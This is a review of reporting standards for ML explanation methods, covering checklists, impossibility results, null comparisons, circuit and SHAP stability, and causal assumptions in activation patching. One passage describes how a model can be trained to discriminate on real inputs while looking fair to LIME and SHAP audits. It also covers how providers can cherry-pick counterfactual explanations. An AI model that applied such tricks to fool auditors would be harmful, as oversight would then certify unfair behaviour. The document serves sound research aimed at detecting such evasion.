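R5 covers the path or sampling strategy, including the number of steps or samples. Without this information, readers can mistake a very crude approximation for the real method. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and a single step, taken at the input, reduces to multiplying each feature by its gradient. In the multiplication example this gives (6, 6), which sums to twice the prediction.

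R6 covers the axioms, which are the mathematical guarantees that the method satisfies under the chosen settings. If authors don't have to state these, they can claim a guarantee that holds for the textbook version of a method but not for the one they ran. Sarpong and Commey seem to make this mistake themselves. Their table of guarantees lists exact Shapley values as unconditionally giving zero to features that the model doesn't depend on. That is true of the interventional version, but the conditional scores of (½, ½) above are a counterexample.

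R7 covers approximation error, sample sizes and seeds. Exact Shapley values for 20 features need about a million evaluations of the value function, so researchers usually estimate them from a sample. A reader who doesn't know the sample size may mistake noise for a real difference between features.

R8 calls for at least one null comparison, either the run on random weights or one on a model retrained with shuffled labels. Without it, readers may accept a heatmap as an explanation even if it has little to do with what the model learned.

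Under R9, authors should report one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. One faithfulness measure is infidelity, the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict for a perturbation and the actual change. If authors report neither faithfulness nor stability, they can publish a plausible picture that nobody has tested against the model.

R10 covers the known failure modes that apply to the paper's own setting. If authors omit them, readers may trust the scores most where the method is weakest, such as when two features are strongly correlated.

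R8 and R9 require tests, although neither has a pass mark. A paper can satisfy the other items briefly. Sarpong and Commey give two sample reports of a few lines each. One is for Integrated Gradients on an image classifier, with a blurred copy of the image as the baseline and 200 steps along the path. The reported integration error is below 1% relative to a run of 2,000 steps.

The other sample report, for a credit-risk model made of decision trees, does not meet the checklist. It gives a faithfulness score but no stability score, although R9 requires both. It also reports a comparison with "random weights" without explaining what a researcher would randomise in a set of decision trees. A worked example for each checklist item, as in CONSORT, would probably help.

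### What the impossibility result proves

The model's prediction changes by 3 if x₁ goes up by 1, and by 2 if x₂ goes up by 1. The pair (3, 2) isn't in the baseline table, so none of the pairs there gives these effects. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general.

Their main theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is the adding-up rule used above, with the model's output averaged over the baseline if the baseline is a distribution. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

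In the set-up, a user wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves a small distance from its current value. The user has two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls, and has to choose between them from the scores alone. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are for the least favourable model in the class. The theorem states that

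specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

for every possible way of reading the scores. A user who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, so no way of reading the scores guarantees a better trade-off than guessing.

A one-feature example shows why. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline 0. Completeness requires the score to equal f(1) − f(0). Model A is f(x) = x. Model B follows 4x up to x = ½ and then 3 − 2x. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so both get a score of 1. But a small increase in x raises the output of model A and lowers that of model B. Conversely, a model that matches A near x = 1 but outputs −5 at the baseline gets a score of 6 instead of 1.

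Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features. They show that for any local behaviour and any score, some model has both. Their result assumes that the baseline has some weight outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of models is flexible enough to behave differently inside and outside that neighbourhood, as neural networks are.

The proof holds the method and the baseline fixed, so the result applies even to a paper that reports both perfectly. The most important consequence for a reporting standard is that a reader may know exactly how a score of 1 was computed and still not know whether the output rises or falls with the feature.

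The theorem is about what a single method can reveal, so it doesn't support Sarpong and Commey's claim that it makes disagreement between methods mathematically unavoidable. In Bilodeau and colleagues' counterexamples, all complete and linear methods give the feature in question the same score, so they agree and are equally uninformative. How often methods disagree in practice, and what it means when they do, are empirical questions.

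The theorem does not prove that attributions are useless. Most methods work correctly on linear models, and the plain gradient can be used to answer questions about sufficiently small changes. The theorem also concerns the worst-case model in a broad class, and attributions might work better on networks trained on real data.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five small tabular datasets and three image datasets, then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see how the output responded. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the response little better than chance. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros (the average of the rescaled tabular data) than with a baseline of each feature's minimum value.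 Bilodeau and colleagues saw no way to know the right baseline in advance without knowing much more about the data and the model.

The tabular results are a serious warning, but the image results are weaker evidence because each "feature" was a single pixel. Readers of a heatmap rarely care whether one pixel is slightly brighter, and the experiment doesn't show whether the map highlights the right region.

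Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that researchers define the question precisely and then answer it as directly as possible. To find out whether a watermark affects a diagnosis, for example, a researcher can change the watermark many times and watch the output. In their example with ten pixels, about 20,000 runs of the model are enough to detect sensitivity to the watermark more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided that the model's output cannot change too abruptly.

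The ten-item checklist lacks an item requiring authors to state what they want readers to conclude from the scores. R1 to R3 come under the heading of specifying the question, but they cover only the model, the features and the reference.

### Fact sheets and explainability cards

An earlier proposal did cover purpose. In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2019) proposed that every explanation method come with a standard description, and included a sample sheet for LIME. The sheet has five headings. Functional requirements include the types of model and data the method handles and how long it takes to run. Operational requirements cover how people use it and what they need to know beforehand. The other headings are usability, safety (for example, how much an explanation leaks about the training data) and validation.

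Two of the operational items would fill the gap in the checklist. Under one, developers should state the method's intended uses, so that nobody applies it in a setting where it hasn't been validated. Under the other, they should tell users explicitly when an explanation is not causal. Sokol and Flach also noticed that software can lose properties that the published algorithm has in theory, so they encourage developers to state whether an entry describes the algorithm, an implementation or a mixture of the two, and to number the versions of each sheet.

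A fact sheet is limited because it describes a method in general, whereas the ten-item checklist describes one use of it. A sheet for Integrated Gradients can include a warning that the method needs a baseline, but not the baseline the tumour team chose. A paper needs both kinds of information, though it could cite a published sheet for the general part.

In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration present an explainability card, designed with medical devices in mind, that combines a description with test results. The description covers the method and its software, the context of use (the audience, task and model), the known limitations and the validation design. It has no separate entry for the baseline or other settings, so a team could complete it and still leave out the information that Sarpong and Commey consider essential.

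The four criteria in the quantitative half are consistency (whether similar inputs get similar explanations), plausibility, fidelity (also called faithfulness) and usefulness. Usefulness is whether the explanation helps clinicians do their job better or faster, which only a study with clinicians can show.

Lago and colleagues tried the first three criteria on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which had a lesion in a known place. They compared two heatmap methods on the same lesion detector. Eigen CAM summarises the main patterns in the network's activations, and Ablation CAM removes parts of the network and records how the prediction changes. The tests revealed differences that a purely descriptive card would not have shown. When the team lowered the simulated radiation dose or rotated the image, the heatmaps changed noticeably although the detector's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM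 did better than Eigen CAM on both fidelity and matching the lesions.

The order of the tests is a weakness. Lago and colleagues want methods to pass tests of consistency, plausibility and fidelity, in that order, before they go to clinicians, although the card sets no pass marks. A faithful heatmap of the pneumonia network would fail on plausibility, and the developers might discard it before testing its fidelity. Lago and colleagues describe a similar case, a heatmap that highlights patient information in the background of a scan, and conclude that developers should evaluate plausibility and fidelity independently. That is good advice, but it conflicts with using plausibility as a filter.

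### Fully specified and still wrong

A defender of disclosure can reply that the scores in the impossibility result correctly measure a well-defined quantity, and that readers are wrong to treat them as measuring something else. This is a fair defence of Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. But authors publish heatmaps to support claims such as "the network uses the tumour", and a precise definition doesn't show that the scores support the claim.

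The defence is weaker for guided backpropagation, an older heatmap method that alters the gradient as it passes back through the network and has no clear definition apart from that procedure. Sarpong and Commey report a finding by Adebayo and colleagues that its heatmaps look much the same after someone replaces the network's weights with random values. A team could state every setting, and another laboratory could reproduce the heatmap exactly, without either learning much about the network.

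Developers can even produce a misleading explanation on purpose. According to Sarpong and Commey, Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can train a model to discriminate on realistic inputs but give harmless outputs on the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP generate. An auditor who ran either method could document every setting correctly and still wrongly conclude that the model was fair.

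Disclosing the settings also doesn't show how authors chose them. A team that tried ten baselines and printed the one that turned the tumour red could complete R3 truthfully. None of the ten items requires authors to report what else they tried. Such an item would take almost no effort to complete, but a referee could not check the answer. It would be safer to have authors print the scores under at least two reasonable baselines, because readers could then see whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

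## The view that explanations are estimates and need uncertainty and null comparisons

A paper can state every setting and still report an explanation that a second run would contradict. SHAP usually relies on a random sample of baseline inputs, and a circuit depends on which prompts the researcher used. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore treats an explanation as an estimate, like a town's average height calculated from a few hundred residents. Readers need an error range to see how much a different sample might have changed the result. They need a null comparison even more urgently, because an explanation can barely change between runs and still be the same for a model with random weights.

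### The salmon and the random network

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain where the signal tracked the photographs. The analysis tested many spots separately and did not correct for the number of tests. A p-value is the probability, if there is nothing to find, of a result at least as strong as the one observed. If a researcher runs 1,000 tests where there is nothing to find and accepts every p-value below 0.05, about 50 will pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, so each of the 1,000 tests would need a p-value below 0.00005.

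*The Dead Salmons* describes a similar experiment on the language model BERT. The researchers gave BERT random weights, fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. They reduced each layer's activations to principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, and tested whether each component correlated with the review being positive or negative. Without a correction, some correlations were significant at the 0.05 level. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

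A correction for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations, which are individually weak. It would not solve the more general problem that probes can succeed on random networks, because their success is often not due to chance. Even a random network turns different words into different numbers, so a sentence containing "awful" gets a different average from one containing "wonderful", and a probe can learn the difference from the labels. Its accuracy shows that the words of a review carry sentiment, but not that BERT has learned anything about sentiment.

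Researchers have run into this problem repeatedly. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation heatmaps change little when a model's weights are randomised. Around the same time, other groups used probes to recover linguistic information from randomised text representations. In 2025, Heap and colleagues found sparse autoencoder features that seemed interpretable in randomly weighted transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Features of a random network can also respond to particular words, so a convincing name for a feature proves little about what a network has learned.

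*The Dead Salmons* argues that many of the fixes so far, such as limiting a probe's capacity or adding random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies, adopted one method at a time. This is a response to researchers who would say that each of these methods had its own flaw and that better methods will fix it. The sparse autoencoder case supports the response, because the method is much newer than the heatmaps of 2018 and produced the same kind of false positive.

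### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons* sets out the argument in a general form. Suppose an explanation e has to answer questions about a model, such as "What would the model output if this component were switched off?" The error of the explanation is

L(e) = E[D(q(model), S_e(q))]

where q is a question, q(model) is the true answer, S_e(q) is the answer that the explanation implies, and D measures the gap between them. The average E is over all the questions that the researcher wants the explanation to answer.

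Estimating L from too few prompts, or from one lucky seed, produces estimation error, which more data and more runs reduce. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind has a high L. For example, a circuit of five connections might be the best possible circuit of that size and still get most prompts wrong. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations share the lowest L, and more data of the same kind cannot separate them. Finally, the quantity measured may not match the claim, as when a paper measures whether a probe can read a concept and concludes that the network computes it. The BERT demonstration has both this mismatch and, in the uncorrected tests, estimation error.

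The reporting steps follow fairly directly:

1. State the behaviour and inputs, the questions that the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation considered and the measure of error.
2. Report how much error remains in the chosen explanation.
3. Say whether the evidence singles out one explanation and, if it doesn't, report the whole set that fits.
4. Give an error range, for example from new seeds, datasets or settings.
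5. Compare the result with explicit null cases, such as networks with random weights.
6. State whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, which assumptions it needs and which alternatives remain open.

Authors don't have to write out the formula, but they should be able to say what its parts are if a referee asks. The list sets no pass mark. The third step is by far the hardest.

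*The Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses, and studies of whether people find an explanation usable. The exemption for exploratory work is fair, but authors could easily abuse it. A paper should not qualify if its methods section describes a circuit as exploratory but its title calls it "the mechanism".

### The randomisation test

The null comparison can be a formal test. For a probe it works as follows:

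1. Choose a statistic T, such as the probe's accuracy on sentences it did not train on.
2. Run the method on the trained network and record the result, T_obs.
3. Build B null networks, for example with the same architecture and fresh random weights.
4. Repeat the whole method on each one, including the training of a new probe, and record T₁ to T_B.
5. Compute p = (1 + the number of null results that equal or exceed T_obs) / (B + 1).

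If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With B random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so getting below 0.05 takes at least 20.

The researchers applied the test to sentiment probes on BERT, using 1,000 sentences and 100 random networks. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but the test could not distinguish any layer from the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers and a larger sample might confirm it. But an author who compared the probes only with guessing would have reported a strong finding that this experiment doesn't support.

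In a second experiment, probes predicted parts of speech. Only probes on the middle layers did better than probes on the random networks, and that margin was much smaller than their margin over a simple guess.

The third experiment tested Gurnee and Tegmark's well-known claim that language models contain a kind of map of the world. The researchers trained probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's embeddings, the vectors it assigns to words before any layer processes them, already explained about 45% of the variation. Adding random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly, ending far above the random ones. So the claim holds up for this model, but much of the "map" is in the embeddings, and the layers add only a little.

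*The Dead Salmons* overstates what the test achieves when it concludes that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain after full randomisation. A test at the 0.05 level still passes up to one random network in twenty. Testing each of BERT's 12 layers separately also brings back the multiple-comparisons problem from the original salmon study. With a Bonferroni correction, each layer would need a p-value of about 0.004. That requires about 240 random networks, because 100 can't produce a p-value below 0.0099. Alternatively, researchers could record only the best layer's accuracy for each network, trained or random, and 20 random networks would again be enough.

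### Which comparison is the right one

The most practical objection is that many null comparisons are possible, and they can lead to opposite conclusions. In the map experiment, the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them, which was the right way to test whether those layers add anything. They would also have had to randomise the embeddings to test whether training had put any geography into the model at all.

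A poorly chosen null can make the test meaningless. One option is to train probes on shuffled sentiment labels. These would score about 50%, and the real probe would easily beat them, but so would a probe trained on the true labels using a BERT with random weights. The comparison therefore can't distinguish a trained BERT from a random one. Another option is to rotate a layer's activations at random, which scrambles what each neuron represents but keeps all the information. That is a sensible null for a claim about single neurons, but it is useless for a linear probe, which can learn the rotated directions just as well and reach the same accuracy.

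*The Dead Salmons* replies that different nulls answer different questions and that authors should report which one they chose. That is true, but it leaves authors free to choose the null that is easiest to beat. A stricter rule would require the null to remove what the paper claims to have found and keep everything else. For the claim that BERT's later layers compute sentiment, the null would be a model with random later layers on top of trained earlier ones. Referees could apply this rule without knowing much statistics, and a standard could name a default null for each type of method.

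### How much circuits vary

Circuits are supposed to be more reliable than probes because researchers find them by intervening on the network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested how much circuits change when the data or settings change. The paper comes from the same Grenoble research unit as *The Dead Salmons*, so it isn't independent support for the argument, but it adds quantitative evidence.

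They used three language models (GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version) and three standard tasks: identifying which person in a sentence receives something, matching a verb to a singular or plural noun, and completing a year so that it is later than a previous one. Exact activation patching requires separate runs for every connection, so they mostly used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each patch from the gradient. This method averages each connection's score over many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring connections as the circuit.

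Connection scores vary a lot across prompts, even before researchers use them to select a circuit. In GPT-2 small, where Méloux and colleagues had enough compute for exact patching, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect. With the gradient approximation, it was often larger than the mean.

They then made 100 bootstrap datasets, each the size of the original, by drawing prompts from it at random and allowing repeats. They found a circuit for each dataset and compared every pair of circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 over all models and tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their connections.

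Stability was higher with fresh datasets (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799) than with bootstrap resampling. This is odd, because new prompts should change a circuit at least as much as resampled old ones. One possible reason is that a bootstrap sample leaves out more than a third of the original prompts and repeats others, so it may exaggerate how much a circuit would change in a real replication. The paraphrasing average also excludes the verb task, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

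Changes of method had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama on the year task, one configuration gave a circuit of 28 connections. A second configuration, which took the median of the scores instead of their sum and patched in activations from an altered prompt instead of average activations, gave a circuit of 10. The sizes and the reported Jaccard index of 0.086 imply that the two circuits share only three connections. Yet they fit almost equally well, as each disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the inputs.

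The results for the other two tasks are weaker evidence, because the same model's circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs under every configuration. Circuits that fail this badly are unsurprisingly unstable. In the terms of *The Dead Salmons*, their main problem is misspecification, and estimation error is second. The study would be more worrying for the field if it had found the same instability in circuits that reproduce the model closely.

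Méloux and colleagues recommend that every circuit paper report the average Jaccard index and the variation in error over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. They also recommend that researchers justify their settings, try alternatives and vary the strength of the intervention. They tentatively suggest a minimum index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, though their own circuits averaged less than that in all three resampling conditions.

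The 0.8 threshold has a further weakness, which they partly acknowledge. The index counts every connection equally, so a circuit with a stable core could fail because its peripheral connections vary. Reporting how often each connection appears across the resamples would be more informative, because readers could then see which parts of the circuit to rely on.

### How much SHAP rankings vary

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, propose roughly this kind of report for feature attributions. They ran SHAP five times on the same trained model and input, each time with a new random sample of 100 rows as the baseline, a sample size common in SHAP's official tutorials. They used four tabular datasets (two on credit, one on diabetes and one on income) and five types of model.

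The results depend heavily on the dataset. With a transformer for tabular data, the five runs disagreed about the most important feature for 8% of applicants in a small German credit dataset, 11% of patients in the diabetes data, and 68% of borrowers in Give Me Some Credit, a larger dataset. A bank using such a model to explain refusals would often give a customer a different main reason after a rerun. Explanations could be unstable even when the model was confident in its prediction.

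Hwang and colleagues also compare the variation with random models of how scores and rankings might fluctuate. They call these models yardsticks and don't claim statistical significance. The models are not null comparisons in the sense used above, because they don't involve a network with nothing to find. The yardstick for the top three features adds little, because replacing just one feature gives a Jaccard distance of 0.5, which is already above the cut-off. They report that 49% of pairs of runs on Give Me Some Credit exceed this yardstick, which means that the top three changed in 49% of pairs.

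By contrast, almost no pairs exceeded the yardstick for the size of the scores. Small changes in score can reorder features when the scores are close together, so reporting only the average change can make an unstable ranking look stable. But this yardstick assumes that the scores in every case add up to 0.4 in absolute size, so it is lenient where the real total is much smaller.

For an applicant whom the model rated a bad risk with 94% probability, the proposed five-run report looks like this:

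| Feature | Median score | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings status | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account status | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
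| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

Hwang and colleagues suggest treating a feature as part of a stable core if it makes the top three in at least four of the five runs. No feature does so here, so readers can see that they shouldn't rely on any single reason. This case is extreme, though, as the median applicant in the same dataset has a stable core of three features. The format is excellent because it shows both situations plainly, and most readers could understand it without knowing what a Jaccard index is.

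Much of this instability is ordinary estimation error, since a larger baseline sample reduces it. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with a different top three fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. On the diabetes data it fell to roughly zero when the baseline was the whole training set. (What such runs cost is a separate question.)

Replacing the random rows with 100 cluster averages gives stable scores with less computation. The runs then agree closely, but the scores measure something different because the baseline has changed. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features from the cluster averages differed from those from the full training data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random rows. Reporting only the stability of the scores would make the cluster averages look better.

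Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, reach a more favourable view of SHAP. They ran each method 50 times on each of 50 inputs and asked how far down the ranking the order is reliable. For two features whose scores have distributions p and q over the runs, they compute

d = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A ranking is k-stable if k is the largest number for which every pair among the top k features is at least a chosen distance apart. On two of four datasets, SHAP gave practically the same scores every time. Conti and colleagues attribute this to the large number of samples. They also seem to have kept the baseline data fixed, whereas Hwang and colleagues drew a new baseline for each run, and this probably explains much of the difference. A claim that SHAP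 is stable therefore means little unless the paper says what the authors varied.

Conti and colleagues include a simple null comparison, an "explainer" that returns random scores. They compare it with DiCE, a program that searches for small changes to an input that would reverse the prediction. On one dataset with a random forest, DiCE was no more stable than the random explainer for 82% of inputs. A developer who runs DiCE many times will therefore have many different explanations to choose from.

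### Choosing the run that suits

Explanations like DiCE's are called counterfactuals. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who is refused a loan. The lender tells her that she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work, but not that she would also have got it if she were a man. The lender claims to prefer explanations that change as few features as possible, and by that criterion it should have given her the explanation that changes only her gender.

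Hinns and colleagues define a counterfactual as cherry-picked if the provider's models and methods can produce another that ranks higher by the provider's own criterion. They ask whether an outside auditor could notice the cherry-picking. In their test case, a provider explains a random forest trained on Adult, a dataset for predicting income, and secretly avoids any explanation that mentions sex, relationship or marital status.

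An auditor with the code, the seeds and the stated criterion has a reasonable chance of detecting that a provider selected the explanation it preferred. When the provider claimed to choose the counterfactual closest to the original input, the auditor could rerun the search and find closer ones. When the provider claimed to change as few features as possible, many candidates tied, and the auditor could detect the selection in none of the first ten cases and 8 of the first 100. But the provider can also look at the candidates first and then announce whichever respectable criterion favours the one it prefers. In one example with five candidates, the explanation with the fewest changes alters gender, while the closest one by a standard distance measure does not.

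Detection is much harder without the seeds. Hinns and colleagues varied the model's seed 50 times and the search's seed 50 times, with and without the ban on sensitive features, and averaged each run over 500 cases. The honest runs, which had no ban, should have needed fewer changes because they had more options, but in 25 of 100 matched pairs the restricted run needed fewer. An auditor who looks for suspiciously poor explanations would miss these cases. An auditor who has only the explanations can prove almost nothing, except in special cases. For example, a provider might claim to use a linear model but report a pattern that no linear model could produce.

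The experiments cover one dataset and mostly one search program, so the 25% figure may not carry over to other settings. Whatever the figure, an auditor who reruns the declared seed and gets the same explanation confirms that the procedure can produce it, but still can't tell how many other runs the provider threw away. Readers of a research paper that shares its code and a single seed have the same problem.

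For this reason, Hinns and colleagues don't want the choice of seeds left to the provider. They suggest declaring a set of seeds in advance or combining the results of several seeds under a fixed protocol. Declaring seeds does little good if the provider can first try a thousand privately and pick the best five. It would be safer for the auditor to choose the seeds after the provider submits the model and code. A journal could do the same by having a referee choose five seeds after a paper is submitted. The criterion and the method also need to be fixed beforehand, and Hinns and colleagues want regulators to agree on these for each field, such as banking.

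### Error ranges when several explanations fit

New seeds and resampled data address estimation error but not non-identifiability, which is the most serious difficulty for the statistical view. *The Dead Salmons* illustrates it with a tiny model. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A researcher tests a candidate circuit by setting every internal node outside it to 0 and checking whether the output still equals X. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass perfectly.

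A method that settles ties alphabetically will return {A} on every resample, giving a Jaccard index of 1.0 and an error range of zero, although {B} fits just as well. A method that settles ties at random will switch between {A} and {B} and get an index of 0 whenever two resamples give different answers, although both answers pass the test. The error range doesn't describe what the researcher doesn't know in either case. Méloux and colleagues also accept that unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it, because noise can produce the same instability.

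A preference for simple explanations doesn't help us choose between {A} and {B}, since they are equally simple. Some researchers insist that the network has one true mechanism. They may be right, but they still need evidence to show which mechanism that is.

Different questions can help. If the researcher forces A to 1 while X is 0, the model outputs 1. The circuit {B} ignores A and predicts 0, so it is wrong. Forcing B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, and only {A, B} survives. In this model anyone can see which interventions to try. In a large network, redundant paths may be active only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate them. (Whether an intervention supports a causal claim also depends on further assumptions.)

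When the evidence can't distinguish between explanations, *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all those that fit, here "either path is sufficient". This is right in principle, but for a network with thousands of connections the set may be enormous, and there is no general procedure for listing it. *The Dead Salmons* leaves this problem to future research. In the meantime, a team that has found a circuit could search again with that circuit's connections excluded and report whether a second circuit fits as well. Failing to find one would not prove that the first is unique, but finding one would show that the first is only one of several sufficient mechanisms, which no number of bootstrap resamples can establish.

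## The view that causal claims need stated assumptions

In the tiny model that outputs 1 when either node A or node B is 1, a researcher who finds the circuit {A} can truthfully report that it reproduces every answer. But the causal claim that the model works through A follows only if no other node does the same job. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want authors to state such conditions, which are called identification assumptions.

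The practice of stating causal assumptions comes from econometrics. Suppose an economist finds that people who took a training course earned €2,000 more the next year than people who didn't. The course caused the difference only if the two groups would otherwise have earned the same. Economists usually state this assumption early in the paper, so a reader who suspects that the people who signed up were more ambitious knows what to dispute. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to copy the habit of stating assumptions and testing at least one, not to adopt econometric methods.

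### What a successful patch establishes

Lin and Liu's slogan is "validation is not identification". Validation shows what happened when the researcher intervened, whereas identification is the reason to think that the result picks out one mechanism rather than another. Suppose patching a component changes a model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". This shows that the new activation can change the answer, but the model may not use that component to recall cities, because the patch may have worked through a path that is normally idle.

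*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes an input x and computes three hidden units, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x. Its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The input reaches the output only through h₃, because h₁ varies with x but isn't connected to the output, and h₂ is connected but always zero.

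When we patch from the input 5 into the input 1, patching h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should, and patching h₁ or h₂ alone does nothing. But researchers often patch a direction, meaning a weighted combination of units, because networks seem to store many concepts that way. One such direction weights h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden units start at (1, 0, 1), and the patch must raise h₁ + h₂ from 1 to 5 by adding the same amount to each. This gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so the patch produces the expected output through h₂, a unit that the network never uses.

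Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and report it in GPT-2 small. For example, the model reads a sentence that mentions Mary and John, then says that John gave a bottle of milk to someone, and it has to supply "Mary". They trained a direction in one of the model's MLP layers (the layers that process each word position separately) so that patching it would make the model act as if the names had come in the other order. On average, the patch removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the figure fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer, which is hard to explain if the layer normally carries this information. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

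Patching along a direction can also succeed. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, that reversed the model's preference on average when patched. Patching still reversed the preference after they removed the part of the direction that the relevant later components cannot read.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the stripping test to h₃ in the toy network and get an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the one direction that everybody accepts seems to fail the test. But they do not rescale the stripped direction to length one, although they note that Makelov and colleagues' code does. Rescaling brings the output back to 5, although they say it would make the result worse. The combination of h₁ and h₂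 then passes as well, because only one direction in this network affects the output, and stripping turns both candidates into it. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works.

Wu and colleagues make a better argument when they point out that the patch in GPT-2's MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so one that removes half of the preference matters. Whether the patch "worked" depends on the measure of success, and authors should have to defend their choice of measure too. The low figure also doesn't rule out the illusion, because Makelov and colleagues found it again in factual recall, where patches did change the model's answers and the effect disappeared after stripping.

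### Patching in both directions

One assumption behind patching is easy to measure. Researchers can run the model on the normal prompt, insert a component's activation from an altered prompt and see how much performance drops. This is called noising. Or they can run the altered prompt, insert the normal activation and see how much performance recovers, which is denoising. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two effects differ by an interaction term:

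interaction = Y(normal) − Y(altered, component normal) − Y(normal, component altered) + Y(altered)

where Y is the output. In the either-or model, let the normal input be 1 and the altered input 0. Noising A has no effect, because B keeps the output at 1. Denoising A raises the output from 0 to 1. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so a researcher who only used noising would conclude that A doesn't matter.

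Vaidyanathan and colleagues used both noising and denoising to rank the attention heads (components that move information between word positions) in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. When the altered prompt swapped the two names, the two rankings correlated at 0.92. When it used three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15. Both rankings can mislead, because noising hides backup heads that take over when others fail, and denoising gives almost no credit to heads that matter only when other heads are active. An author who reports only one ranking assumes that the interaction is small, which a second set of runs would test.

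### Assumptions by method

Lin and Liu list the main assumptions for four kinds of method. In one of these methods, causal abstraction, a researcher writes a short program that might describe what the network does and looks for activations that correspond to the program's variables. The researcher then swaps those activations between inputs and checks whether the output changes as the program predicts.

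| Method | Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Circuit completeness | The components account for every causal path |
| | Pathway exclusivity | The patch does not switch on a dormant parallel path |
| | Metric sufficiency | The output measure captures the behaviour in question |
| Sparse autoencoders | Dictionary basis recoverability | The features are the model's own, not one arbitrary set among many |
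| | Feature atomicity | No feature splits into simpler ones |
| | Monosemanticity | Each feature has one meaning |
| | Feature completeness | The features include everything that matters causally |
| Causal abstraction | Alignment faithfulness | The match between network and program survives intervention |
| | Optimisation validity | The search found a real match, not a statistical artefact |
| Probing with ablation | Causal locality | The concept sits in a few neurons or a small set of directions |
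| | Intervention completeness | Ablation removes the whole concept |
| | Behavioural sufficiency | The change in behaviour reflects that concept |

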